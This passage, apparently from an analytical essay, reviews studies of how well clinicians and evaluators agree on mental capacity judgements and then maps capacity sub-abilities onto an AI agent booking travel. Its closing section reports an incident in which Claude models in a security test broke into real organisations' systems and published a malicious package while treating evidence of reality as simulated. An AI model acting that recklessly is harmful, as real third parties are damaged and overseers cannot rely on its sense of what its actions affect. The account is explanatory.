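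With three or more raters, researchers can average the kappas for every pair or use a group measure such as Fleiss' kappa, which is based on how many pairs agree about each case. If three of four psychiatrists find a patient incapable, three of the six possible pairs agree, so a three-to-one majority counts as 50% agreement. In *Disciplinary trends in spatial concept associations*, four experts sorted words as belonging to mathematics, geography, both or neither. They agreed 82.3% of the time, against 25% expected by chance, so kappa was (0.823 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.76. A group figure can hide one rater who disagrees with the others, which is a good reason to publish the figures for each pair too.

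All these measures require each rater to choose one category per case. This is awkward for court judgments, where a passage may contain two rationales. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova's fuzzy kappa lets raters divide a passage's weight between categories. Two raters' agreement on each category is the smaller of the weights they gave it.

For example, one coder might assign a passage half to appreciation and half to reasoning, while another assigns it entirely to appreciation. The credit for each ability is the smaller of the two coders' shares, so the passage gets 0.5 for appreciation and 0 for reasoning, or half a match in total. Chance agreement allows for partial matches in the same way. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova tried this on 100 photographs of Peru, which two coders sorted into 20 categories. Fuzzy kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.76 when they counted only each coder's first choice.

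### Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial"

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. For example, the vets' kappa of 0.18 for left eyes is "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale but "poor" on two others.

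The level of agreement that researchers expect has also changed over time. The researchers who tested the third edition of the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, regarded kappas above 0.7 as good agreement. Spitzer and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* that other researchers considered 0.4 to 0.6 "a realistic goal" for the fifth edition.

How much agreement is enough depends on the verdict's consequences for the patient. If two assessors each judge that half the patients lack capacity, a "substantial" kappa of 0.65 means that they agree on 82.5% of patients and disagree on more than one in six. That much disagreement may be acceptable in a study comparing groups of patients, but it is a lot when the verdict determines whether someone can go home.

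### The reliability test of the court typology

Kane and colleagues used fuzzy kappa because a passage could contain more than one rationale, as 10% eventually did. Two of the typology's authors independently coded 138 passages from 12 judgments. Kappa was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.71) for the nine main categories and 0.57 (0.48 to 0.65) when they counted the subcategories separately, making thirteen categories.

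They call the first result substantial agreement and the second moderate, using Landis and Koch's labels. But both intervals cross the boundary between the two labels, and Kirilenko and Stepchenkova had said that fuzzy kappa still needed its own verbal scale.

If the 138 passages had the same mix of categories as the full set, the coders agreed on roughly 70% of them, compared with about a quarter expected by chance. This is a decent result for sorting narrative text into nine partly overlapping categories. It shows that two people who designed the scheme can sort written reasons in much the same way.

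The test provides little evidence about the rarer categories. At the rates in the full set, 138 passages would include about six on valuing or caring and two on impulsiveness. The coders could have disagreed about all of these without changing kappa much. So the result does not show whether anyone can reliably separate a failure to value from a failure to appreciate, one of the hardest distinctions in the typology.

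The intervals may also be too narrow if the calculation treated passages from the same judgment as unrelated. Kowalska and colleagues warn that a dog's two eyes tend to be alike, so treating them as unrelated cases makes a result look more precise than it is. Passages from one judgment also tend to be alike, because they concern the same person and often the same expert, so 138 passages from 12 judgments provide less information than 138 passages from 138 judgments would.

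The coders also had an easier task than someone starting with a whole judgment. Kane had already extracted the passages, so the two coders did not have to agree on which sentences contained a rationale.

Outsiders would probably agree less, because they would have the written definitions but not the coders' rounds of discussion. A Department of Veterans Affairs (2021) publication cites a study in which 176 clinicians rated capacity from written case descriptions. Their kappa was only 0.31, and agreement was lowest for appreciation and reasoning. Judging capacity is a different task from sorting reasons, but the low agreement on appreciation is still a concern because it is the typology's largest category. Researchers could test outsiders' agreement fairly easily by giving social workers and barristers the definitions and a set of passages to sort.

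High agreement among outside raters would not show that assessors interviewing a person would also agree. A judgment already gives an explanation, such as that a woman cannot picture living elsewhere, whereas an assessor has to decide what to ask her and work out the explanation from her replies.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two assessors who see the same person may disagree for at least four reasons. Researchers can use different study designs to tell these reasons apart, but they cannot do so from a single kappa.

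| Source of disagreement | Example | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Different interviews | Only one assessor asks about nights alone | Record two interviews with each patient, and have the same rater judge both |
| Different readings of one interview | One rater hears disbelief and another hears pride | Have several raters describe and rate each ability from the same recording |
| Different strictness | Two raters notice the same flashes of insight, but only one thinks they are enough | Give raters the same written cases, with the facts stated and the ability declining in steps |
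| One rater changing over time | A psychiatrist becomes stricter after a patient comes to harm | Have the rater judge the same recordings again weeks later, without seeing the earlier verdicts |

In the design closest to ordinary practice, two assessors interview the patient separately. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* explains that the field trials for the fifth edition of the DSM used this design. But all four sources of disagreement can lower agreement here, and the patient may also have changed between interviews. In the worked example, the hospital interviewers saw each patient one to seven days apart. Cairns and colleagues call their measure a hybrid of agreement between raters and agreement over time, and expect it to give lower kappas than having both raters judge the same interview.

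Two MacCAT-T interviews about the same decision can also differ because different people wrote the scripts. *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, a review of capacity instruments, discusses this problem using the term "inter-item-writer reliability". Researchers could test this reliability by asking two people to write scripts for the same decision and giving both versions to the same patients.

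When raters score the same recorded interview, their disagreements cannot come from differences between interviews. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three consultants each interviewed 13 patients and rated recordings of the other 26, so all three rated all 39. However, a rater listening to a recording cannot ask a question that the interviewer forgot. If the same raters also interview the same patients separately, the difference in agreement between the two methods gives a rough idea of how much differences between interviews affect the ratings.

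Raters who share a recording may still differ in how they interpret it or in how strict they are. Cairns and colleagues found both problems when their raters discussed the cases they had disagreed on. In one case, the problem was interpretation, because the raters could not tell whether a patient's odd language came from illness or from speaking English as a second language. In others, the raters differed mostly in strictness. Some accepted a temporary glimpse of insight as enough for capacity, while others thought any significant fluctuation meant incapacity.

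A difference in strictness alone can lower kappa a great deal. Suppose two assessors would rank 100 patients in the same order from least to most able, but one judges the lowest 10 incapable and the other the lowest 30. They agree on 80 patients, but chance agreement is 66%, so kappa is only 0.41. These assessors need to agree on a threshold. More training in how to interpret patients' answers would not help, because they already interpret them identically.

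Written cases are a good way to study how strict assessors are because they leave less to interpret. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of support for people with dementia who are making advance care decisions, plans to use a written case of mild dementia to compare nurses with doctors and psychotherapists. Experts will also judge recordings of assessments by dementia care managers. A single case can show whether one profession is more lenient about that patient, but not each assessor's threshold for competence. Kappa is also useless with a single case, because any split among the raters gives a Fleiss' kappa slightly below zero, whether they divide 9 to 1 or 5 to 5. Percentages are more informative.

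How consistently each rater repeats their own judgements affects how researchers should interpret agreement between raters. Suppose a psychiatrist reaches the same verdict on 85% of recordings when she judges them a second time, and agrees with an equally consistent colleague on 84%. Almost all of their disagreement could come from each being inconsistent. If so, teaching them a common standard would achieve little. It would probably help more to have each of them judge every recording twice and review the cases where their own two verdicts differed.

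## Whether breaking the judgement down makes raters agree more

The most direct evidence that a breakdown helps comes from two small American studies of doctors judging people with Alzheimer's disease. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease* (Marson, 1997), five physicians watched videotaped interviews in which 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's and 16 healthy older people answered the same standard questions about consenting to treatment. The physicians worked in geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine or neurology and had experience judging competence in dementia, but they did not know who had a diagnosis. After each tape they gave only an overall judgement of competent or incompetent.

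The five physicians agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, which was not significantly better than chance, and seven of the ten pairs of physicians disagreed significantly. If the 56% is an average over pairs, it reflects less agreement than it seems to, because that average can't fall below 40%. When five people choose between two verdicts, the most even split is three to two, which still leaves four of the ten pairs in agreement.

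Marson also reports a kappa of 1.00 for the healthy people. This seems inconsistent with 98% agreement, because ordinary kappa reaches 1 only when raters never disagree.

Three years later, in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, Marson (2000) asked five physicians from the same specialties to judge whether a person was competent under each of five legal standards, and then to give their own overall verdict. They did this for each of 62 tapes, which showed 10 healthy people and 21 patients with Alzheimer's (10 mild, 11 moderate) taking the CCTI, in which people make two imaginary medical decisions, one about a tumour and one about a heart condition.

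| Judgement about the patients | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a choice (2000) | 84% | Not significantly above chance |
| Appreciating consequences (2000) | 67% | Not significantly above chance |
| Giving rational reasons (2000) | Between 67% and 84% | 0.39 |
| Understanding the situation and choices (2000) | Between 67% and 84% | 0.57 |
| Overall verdict after judging the standards (2000) | 76% | 0.48 |
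| Overall verdict alone (1997) | 56% | 0.14 |

The physicians' overall verdicts were much more consistent than in 1997. Agreement on the separate standards was less impressive. It was highest on stating a choice, probably because nearly every patient could do it, so the physicians would often have agreed even by chance. Of the standards with a significant kappa, only understanding had a higher kappa than the overall verdict.

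The physicians' overall verdicts followed their judgements of understanding and reasoning most closely. Two physicians could therefore disagree about whether a patient appreciated the consequences and still reach the same verdict.

### What else changed between the two studies

Marson concluded that knowing the legal standards can make doctors' judgements more consistent. His university, UAB, went further in a press release, saying that using the standards "led" doctors to agree in more than three quarters of cases. But the 76% is the average agreement between physicians, not the share of patients on whom all five agreed. Neither study randomly assigned physicians to judge with or without the standards, and the two studies used different patients and interviews.

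The biggest problem is that the two studies used different patients. All the patients in the first study had mild Alzheimer's, a stage at which capacity is often in doubt. More than half of those in the second had moderate Alzheimer's, and most of these moderate cases were probably easier to judge.

Suppose the breakdown made no difference, and the physicians in the second study agreed about the 10 mild patients only 56% of the time, as in the first. If they agreed 95% of the time about the 11 moderate patients, nearly all of whom they found incompetent, average agreement would be (10 × 0.56 + 11 × 0.95) / 21, or 76%, which is the figure Marson reported. Kappa would rise too, to about 0.37 if they found half of the mild patients incompetent, and to about 0.47 if they found a third incompetent. The real figures for the two groups may have been quite different, but the change of patients could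 explain most or all of the improvement.

Learning the definitions may also have helped the physicians agree. *Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults* (2007), a review that covers both studies, attributes the improvement to "training on legal standards". It also cites evidence that physicians had based their verdicts on different cognitive skills. If one doctor pays most attention to a patient's memory and another to how fluently she speaks, a shared definition could bring their verdicts closer even if they don't rate each standard.

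Breaking the judgement down can also reduce agreement, because errors accumulate across ratings if failing any one of them means a finding of incapacity. Two assessors who each made one overall judgement with a 5% error rate would disagree about 9.5% of capable patients. If they each made four independent ratings with the same error rate, they would disagree about 30% of them. Using four ratings would probably increase agreement about people who lack several abilities, so the net effect would depend on the patients. The physicians in the second study did not have to find a patient incapable because of a single failure, since they made their own overall judgement at the end.

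### Reliable verdicts from less reliable parts

In the study by Cairns and colleagues of psychiatric inpatients in London, raters also judged both overall competence and the separate abilities. The two interviewers used the MacCAT-T and an ordinary clinical interview. Their overall verdicts had a kappa of 0.82, but they agreed less about the separate abilities. A senior clinician also scored the abilities from interview transcripts, so the researchers could compare raters who had judged the same conversation.

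| Ability (weighted kappa) | Two interviewers, separate interviews | Interviewer 1 and clinician, same interview | Interviewer 2 and clinician, same interview, with a case summary for the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Understanding the option of no treatment | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Appreciation | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Expressing a choice | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

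Raters who scored the same interview agreed very well on understanding, so much of the disagreement about it seems to have come from differences between the two interviews, or from changes in the patient during the days between them. Agreement on reasoning hardly improved when raters scored the same interview without the case summary, apparently because they interpreted the same answers differently.

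The interviewers agreed more about the verdict than about the separate abilities. Cairns and colleagues think this is because the interviewers also based the verdict on what they had learned from the clinical interview. The verdict is also less precise than the scores. If one interviewer gives a patient 5 out of 6 for understanding and the other gives 4, both may still think she clearly has capacity.

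Combining several ratings can also cancel out random errors. Test designers estimate this effect with the Spearman–Brown formula:

combined reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is the reliability of each one. The five kappas from the separate interviews average 0.56. If each rating has that reliability, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.86 for the combined score. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that all five ratings measure the same thing and have unrelated errors, and the interviewers did not simply add up their scores. But it shows how an overall judgement can be reliable even when the separate ratings behind it are fairly unreliable.

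A hospital that wants to help a patient regain capacity needs to know which ability has failed, but the two interviewers agreed less consistently on this than on whether the patient had capacity. If one assessor attributes the incapacity to poor reasoning, a second may well agree that the patient lacks capacity but attribute it to something else.

Cairns and colleagues say their results suggest that semi-structured interviews such as the MacCAT-T improve reliability. Their study could not test this, because neither interviewer judged any patient without the MacCAT-T. The interviewers did ask a member of each patient's clinical team, usually a nurse, whether the patient had capacity. This is the nearest the study came to a comparison, and the average kappa between interviewers and staff was only 0.51. But the staff also knew the patients better and had not conducted the same interviews, so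 the lower figure does not show what the MacCAT-T contributed.

### How case summaries affected agreement

Cairns and colleagues also recruited a panel of three consultant psychiatrists and a consultant psychologist to judge capacity from the transcripts. The panel used a draft of the definition that later went into the Mental Capacity Act, and their only training was a brief discussion of how to apply it. They gave an overall verdict on each patient and, if they found incapacity, marked which criteria the patient had failed.

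In the first round, the panel read only transcripts of interviewer 1's sessions. Average kappa across all ten pairs of raters, counting the interviewer as the fifth rater, was 0.60. In the second round, the panel read interviewer 2's transcripts with summaries of about 200 words covering the reason for admission, previous psychiatric care and any risk of harm. Average kappa rose to 0.84, and the number of patients on whom at least four of the five raters agreed rose from 48 to 53.

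The summaries probably helped. A patient who says that his neighbours want him evicted could be deluded or right, and a rater may not be able to tell which from the transcript alone. The summaries also gave the panel some of the background that the interviewers already had. But this cannot fully explain the higher agreement, because the panel members also agreed more with one another. Their average kappa rose from 0.60 to about 0.8, although all four members had the same material as one another in each round.

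Practice is another possible explanation, because the panel read every transcript without a summary before reading any with one. One panel member changed much more than the others. This person's average kappa with the other four raters rose from about 0.5 to 0.89, while the average among those four rose from 0.67 to about 0.8. This rater may have found the summaries especially useful, or may have settled on a standard closer to everyone else's while reading the first 55 transcripts. The researchers discouraged the panel from discussing their individual methods between rounds, but acknowledge that experience may have contributed. They could have separated the two explanations by giving half of the panel the summaries first.

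The second round also shows that clinicians can agree very well without scoring each ability. Only one of the four panel members also gave MacCAT-T scores. In the first round, this person agreed with the other three slightly better than they agreed with each other (average kappas of 0.66 and 0.54), but in the second round this person agreed with them less well (0.76 and 0.85). One person's results prove very little, but they don't suggest that scoring the parts produced the high agreement. The structured interview, the shared definition and the case history may have been enough.

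When the raters discussed the disputed cases, they found that most disagreements were about how much inconsistency in reasoning and appreciation to tolerate. For reasoning, the lenient view was that some good reasoning during the interview was enough if it fitted the patient's final decision. The stricter view was that anything beyond trivial contradictions showed incapacity. Rating reasoning separately would reveal this kind of dispute but would not resolve it unless the raters also agreed on how much contradiction was too much.

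The raters also thought they had probably been more willing to find capacity in patients who accepted treatment. A shared bias like this can increase agreement while making the judgements less accurate. Considering the risks to the patient helped in the discussion, but the raters still could not agree about the two patients they had disagreed about in the second round.

### Why agreement varies so much between studies

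In a similar study at a teaching hospital, a panel of experts judged whether 40 people admitted with acute medical problems were capable. The experts read transcripts of interviews that used the MacCAT-T and a second instrument, Thinking Rationally About Treatment, and their average kappa was 0.76. The patients they all thought capable were more cognitively intact, and more likely to be living independently, than the patients they all thought incapable. Patients the experts disagreed about fell in between.

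A simple model shows how case mix could affect kappa. Suppose that some patients are so clear that every rater gets them right, that half of these have capacity, and that each rater's verdict on the rest is a coin toss. Kappa then equals the proportion of clear patients, so a kappa of 0.82 would mean that 82% were clear, and 0.14 that only 14% were. Real borderline cases are not coin tosses, because some raters are consistently stricter than others. Even so, differences in case mix could make the same doctors look very reliable on one ward and unreliable in a memory clinic.

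Experienced raters still disagree. In *Variability of Judgments of Capacity* (Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2011), five experienced consultation psychiatrists, who advise other hospital doctors, judged 555 videotaped interviews with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. The interviews covered three decisions: appointing someone to make research decisions for them, joining an imaginary drug trial, and joining an imaginary trial of brain surgery. Kappa for pairs of psychiatrists ranged from 0.17 to 0.64. For the whole group, it was between 0.40 and 0.45, depending on the decision.

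| Raters' verdicts | Patients | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marson, 1997 | 29 with mild Alzheimer's | Same videotapes | 0.14 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2011 | 188 with Alzheimer's | Same videotapes | 0.40–0.45 |
| Marson, 2000 | 21 with mild or moderate Alzheimer's | Same videotapes | 0.48 |
| Cairns and colleagues, first round | 55 psychiatric inpatients | Same transcripts | 0.60 |
| Teaching hospital panel | 40 medical inpatients | Same transcripts | 0.76 |
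| Cairns and colleagues, two interviewers | 55 psychiatric inpatients | Separate interviews | 0.82 |
| Cairns and colleagues, second round | 55 psychiatric inpatients | Same transcripts with summaries | 0.84 |

The three studies of Alzheimer's disease have the lowest kappas in the table. This fits the explanation that agreement depends heavily on how many patients are close to the threshold, although the studies also differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues found that some of their psychiatrists were stricter than others, and that each psychiatrist was only moderately consistent when judging the same interview twice. Hospital psychiatrists are often asked whether a patient can refuse treatment but seldom whether someone can volunteer for experimental brain surgery, and Kim and colleagues thought that this inexperience with research decisions had also contributed to the low agreement.

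The reasons for differences in strictness are less clear. Research on older adults has linked clinicians' capacity ratings to their views on how much patients should be involved in medical decisions, and to their emotional reactions to the patient. In one experiment, 99 clinicians each watched a taped interview about either a drug trial or a neurosurgery trial. Those who saw the same tape disagreed considerably, but the researchers could not explain this by differences between the clinicians.

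If raters disagree mainly because some are stricter than others, a list of abilities needs clear instructions on what counts as failing each one. Without them, a psychiatrist who judges overall competence strictly could judge each of the four abilities just as strictly.

### Evaluators in ordinary court cases

Raters in research studies know that someone is checking their agreement. In Hawaii, researchers could measure agreement in ordinary practice because the courts order three independent mental health evaluations in felony cases. The court appoints all three evaluators, so being hired by one side can't bias them. Neil Gowensmith, Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini reviewed reports on three legal questions and summarised the results in *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (The Jury Expert, 2013).

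The researchers counted how often all three evaluators agreed, which is a harder test than agreement between two people. When three people split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees. The table therefore gives the results converted to average agreement between pairs, along with approximate kappas, calculated from the published figures where possible.

| Legal question | All three agreed | Agreement between pairs | Approximate kappa |
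|---|---|---|---|
| Competence to stand trial, first evaluation | 71% | 81% | 0.43–0.55 |
| Competence to stand trial, re-evaluation after treatment | 61% | 74% | Too little detail |
| Sanity at the time of the crime | 55% | 70% | 0.35 |
| Readiness for release from hospital | 53% | 69% | 0.24 |

Agreement was highest on the most clearly defined question. To be competent to stand trial, a defendant has to understand the charges factually and rationally and be able to help a lawyer with the defence. For release, the only statutory test is whether the person can "be safely managed in the community". The researchers asked 46 evaluators to rank 21 factors that might matter for release. The evaluators largely agreed about past violence, but no more than half supported any other factor. They were almost evenly divided over how to interpret the statutory test.

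This supports the idea that naming the relevant abilities helps, because evaluators will struggle to agree if they interpret the question differently. But the questions differ in difficulty. Competence to stand trial concerns what a defendant can do now, while sanity requires evaluators to reconstruct someone's state of mind during a crime, and release requires them to predict future behaviour. A clearer statute might improve agreement about release but still leave it lower than agreement about competence.

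The two sets of competence evaluations show that the cases themselves affect agreement. The legal test was the same in both, but agreement among all three evaluators fell from 71% to 61% when defendants returned after treatment. Many of them had probably improved enough to be close to the threshold. Such a drop without any change in the criteria is a good reason to be cautious about the difference between Marson's two studies.

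Disagreement was also informative. The courts released 43 of the patients whose readiness the evaluators had assessed, and the researchers followed them for up to three years. About 34% of those whom all the evaluators had thought ready went back to hospital (apparently 10 of 29), compared with 71% of those the evaluators had disagreed about (apparently 10 of 14). The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that the evaluators often disagreed because the cases really were uncertain. A method that forced them to agree would have hidden that uncertainty from the judge.

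### Why naming the parts is not enough

In a recent Italian study, clinicians rated each sub-ability but still disagreed. Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (*Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, 2024) had five doctors interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia. The doctors were a psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a specialist in legal medicine. After each unstructured interview, the doctor rated the patient from 0 to 100 on understanding, evaluating information, reasoning and expressing a choice.

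The researchers measured the correlation between the ratings of each pair of doctors, where 1 means that the two doctors' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Ability | Lowest correlation between two doctors | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Evaluating | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Expressing a choice | −0.01 | 0.53 |

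The raters may have agreed even less than these figures suggest, because correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one doctor gave every patient 30 points fewer than a colleague did, their scores would still correlate perfectly.

The doctors shared a list of abilities but little else. Each asked about a situation from their own specialty, so the anaesthetist and the geriatrician were discussing different decisions. The lowest correlations all involved the specialist in legal medicine, so one unusual rater may have accounted for some of the spread.

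*The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* reported much better agreement with a similar list of abilities. Three psychiatrists had the MacCAT-T's questions and scoring system and judged the same interviews. Their intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between numerical ratings, were between 0.96 and 1 for the four abilities. The paper also cites a systematic review of studies of psychiatric patients, in which the median kappa for capacity was 0.81 when assessors used an instrument.

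The contrast suggests that shared questions and scoring rules matter more than the names of the abilities. It does not show that rating the abilities improves the verdict, because the Greek psychiatrists did not give one. Di Fazio and colleagues recommend standardised tools, including their own scale. They tested whether the scale's items gave consistent results, which is different from testing whether two raters using it agree.

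People who assess health professionals also choose between rating separate skills and making one overall, or "global", judgement. In *Reliability and validity testing of the medicines related consultation assessment tool* (Middleton, Grimes and colleagues, 2022), 13 pharmacy educators rated 15 recorded consultations with actors playing the patients. They rated five sections of each consultation as below expectations, competent or excellent, using written descriptions of each level, and then gave an overall rating.

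The researchers used Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters rank the consultations, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

| Part of the consultation | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.68 |
| Gathering information | 0.80 |
| Shared decision-making | 0.90 |
| Closing the consultation | 0.80 |
| Behaviour throughout | 0.84 |
| Overall rating | 0.85 |

The overall rating was more reliable than four of the five parts, much as the verdicts in London were more reliable than the scores for separate abilities. But the educators based their overall ratings on the sections, so the study does not show how well they would have agreed without the sections. They had also practised on three other recordings and discussed their ratings. The researchers had deliberately chosen five poor, five competent and five excellent consultations, which are easier to rank than 15 borderline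 ones. The overall ratings still varied most for the middle group.

Structured scales do not always produce agreement. In *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, six experienced raters independently used two scales to assess how well therapists delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, and agreement was low on both. The researchers argue that this result is realistic and that the higher figures people often cite are unlikely to apply outside the settings that produced them. The same is probably true of capacity instruments, because three colleagues on one Greek ward may share habits that other raters could not learn from a scoring manual.

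### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a breakdown with an overall judgement under the same conditions. The most direct test would be to show the same recorded interviews to two randomly chosen groups of assessors. One group would give only an overall verdict, while the other would rate each ability before giving one. If the second group's verdicts agreed more, differences in the patients or interviews could not explain it.

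Each assessor should use only one method, since someone who had just rated appreciation and reasoning would probably keep thinking about them when asked for a simple yes or no. Both groups would also need the same legal definitions and case histories, because the physicians who rated the standards in Marson's studies may have benefited mainly from learning what those standards were. The London and Italian results both suggest that one unusual rater can have a large effect on the average, so each group would need many more than five assessors.

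Random assignment is practical. In the experiment with 99 clinicians, the researchers randomly chose which of the two tapes each clinician watched. Much of the sample should be borderline patients, because assessors already agree about most of the clear ones, so breaking the judgement down can't improve agreement much for them.

Knowing whether raters agree more when the judgement is broken down would be useful in ordinary care. According to *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, there is still no standardised procedure for assessing whether people with Alzheimer's have the capacity to make medical decisions. The treating physician decides, and physicians can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

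*Project DECIDE II* could provide part of the answer with a small change to its design. In its planned online study, all participants will read the criteria for capacity before the written case. This will show how far the professions agree when everyone has the criteria, but not whether the criteria affect agreement. To test that, the researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to judge the case before seeing the criteria, and use several cases instead of one.

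## Which sub-abilities an AI agent would need in order to act for a user

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, such as by searching websites, sending messages and paying for things. Before handing it a task, a user has to judge whether it can make the decisions involved. No published study appears to have used a capacity typology to make this judgement about AI agents, so the mapping below is an untested proposal.

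The closest published work addresses different questions. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) uses the four-abilities model, apparently to discuss the autonomy of people who deal with machine-learning systems. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) extends a model of human clinical decisions to medical AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the understanding of people who make safety decisions about AI, and tests it by asking them to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise.

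In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train an agent to speak for them in planning future medical care, in case they lost capacity. Participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, but they could still correct it, so this result doesn't show how well it would speak for them once they couldn't.

### What does not carry over from capacity law

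English law presumes capacity and tolerates unwise choices because it protects people's right to decide for themselves. An AI agent has no such right and uses authority that the user has given it and can take back. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the technical definition of an AI agent does not require it to have legal authority to act, although its actions can have the same legal consequences as a human agent's.

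So anyone who wants to rely on an agent should look for evidence that it is competent, rather than presume it. Wrongly judging an agent incompetent also does much less harm than wrongly judging a person incompetent, which could have kept KK in a nursing home against her will. The agent's user would only have to book her own flight. And an agent that wastes a man's savings on a terrible holiday has failed, even though he is free to waste them that way himself.

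The Act's rule that an impairment must cause the inability has no purpose here either, because a user can take a task away from an agent whatever causes its mistakes.

Risk-based thresholds are easier to defend for AI agents than for patients like Hansel, because they can overrule a patient's own decision in order to protect him. A user who requires more ability from an agent before it spends £3,000 than before it spends £30 is protecting herself without overruling anyone.

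The central idea of the functional model carries over to AI agents. An agent may be competent to rebook a flight but not to argue with the airline about compensation, and an update to the underlying model could change either. The duty to help people decide also has a counterpart, since an agent may need only clearer instructions or a better search tool.

When an AI agent acts on a user's authority, the closer legal comparison is agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law to AI using the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative American summary from 2006. Human agents must stay within their authority, interpret instructions reasonably, tell the person they act for about important facts, and be loyal.

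Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying the rules of agency law directly to software, which does not respond to incentives and penalties as people do. They instead treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. This approach suits a list of sub-abilities, because the list can describe what a good agent does without settling whether software can owe anyone a duty.

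### The nine sub-abilities in one task

Suppose Ms Amari is due to fly from London to Lisbon on Thursday evening for a meeting at 10 on Friday morning, and the airline cancels her flight. She asks her AI agent to get her to Lisbon in time and to spend no more than £300. The agent can search travel sites and pay with her card.

| Sub-ability | What it would mean in the agent | Behaviour that would show a failure | Result |
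|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp information or concepts | Reading fares, times and ticket rules correctly | Takes a non-refundable fare for a refundable one | Transfers |
| Imagine or abstract | Predicting what untried options and actions would lead to | Claims a refund without foreseeing that this also cancels her return flight | Changes |
| Remember | Keeping track of limits and finished steps until the job is done | Buys a second ticket after losing track of the first | Transfers, with a stricter standard |
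| Appreciate | Applying what it knows to the booking it is making | States that a fare is non-refundable, then buys it to "hold" the seat | Transfers |
| Value or care | Giving each consideration the weight that the user gives it | Saves £40 with a flight that lands after the meeting starts | Changes |
| Think non-impulsively | Checking before a step that it cannot undo | Pays for the first fare under £300 without checking the date | Transfers |
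| Reason | Comparing options, and dropping a plan when the facts change | Keeps trying to book a sold-out flight | Transfers |
| Give coherent reasons | Explaining a choice in a way that fits what it did | Says it chose the fastest flight when it chose the cheapest | Changes |
| Express a stable preference | Nothing, because the preference belongs to the user | None | Drops out |

In the court cases, imagining often meant picturing life somewhere unfamiliar. For an AI agent, the useful part of this ability is foresight. A rater can check it by comparing the agent's predictions with what happens, without needing to know whether the agent pictures anything.

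Under the Act, retaining information briefly can be enough, but Ms Amari's agent needs to keep to the £300 limit through every search and payment, which might take an hour. It could store the limit in a file, much as a patient might use a notebook.

All three subcategories of appreciation apply to an AI agent. For example, an agent that reports a hotel confirmation it never received has something like a false memory. However, an agent's awareness of its own limits should count, unlike CT's insight into his impairment. If the agent cannot see whether a seat is still on sale, Ms Amari depends on it to tell her that.

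When raters assess an agent's valuing, they don't have to distinguish an inability to care from unusual priorities, as they do with a person, because the law does not protect an agent's priorities. If Ms Amari puts punctuality first and the agent puts price first, the agent is wrong. But she has not told it everything she cares about, such as whether she would rather land at midnight or leave home at four in the morning.

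Impulsiveness was rare in the court judgments but will probably matter more in agents, which can spend money in a second. The failure is paying without checking first, not acting quickly, since an agent might compare fifty fares in that second.

Giving good reasons is weaker evidence of competence in an agent than in a person, because language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything. Ms Amari still needs an explanation so that she can check the result. The agent also shouldn't hold to stable preferences when hers change. If she decides to join the meeting by video instead, it should adjust its plan. Raters would have to test consistency separately, by checking whether the agent handles the same request the same way each time.

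The same bad result can have several causes. If the agent books a £340 flight despite a £300 limit, it may have forgotten the limit, misread a price in euros, or decided that arriving on time was worth another £40. Repeating the limit would help only with the first. As with Mrs Lowe, knowing which ability failed lets the user work out what to try next.

### A possible failure of appreciation

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated and published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

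Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it did not address whether the evidence was real.

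This looks like a failure of appreciation. Like the woman with gangrenous feet, the model could recognise the signs in general but did not apply them to its own situation. Anthropic does not use the term "appreciation", but describes one problem as "biased reasoning" and another as "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

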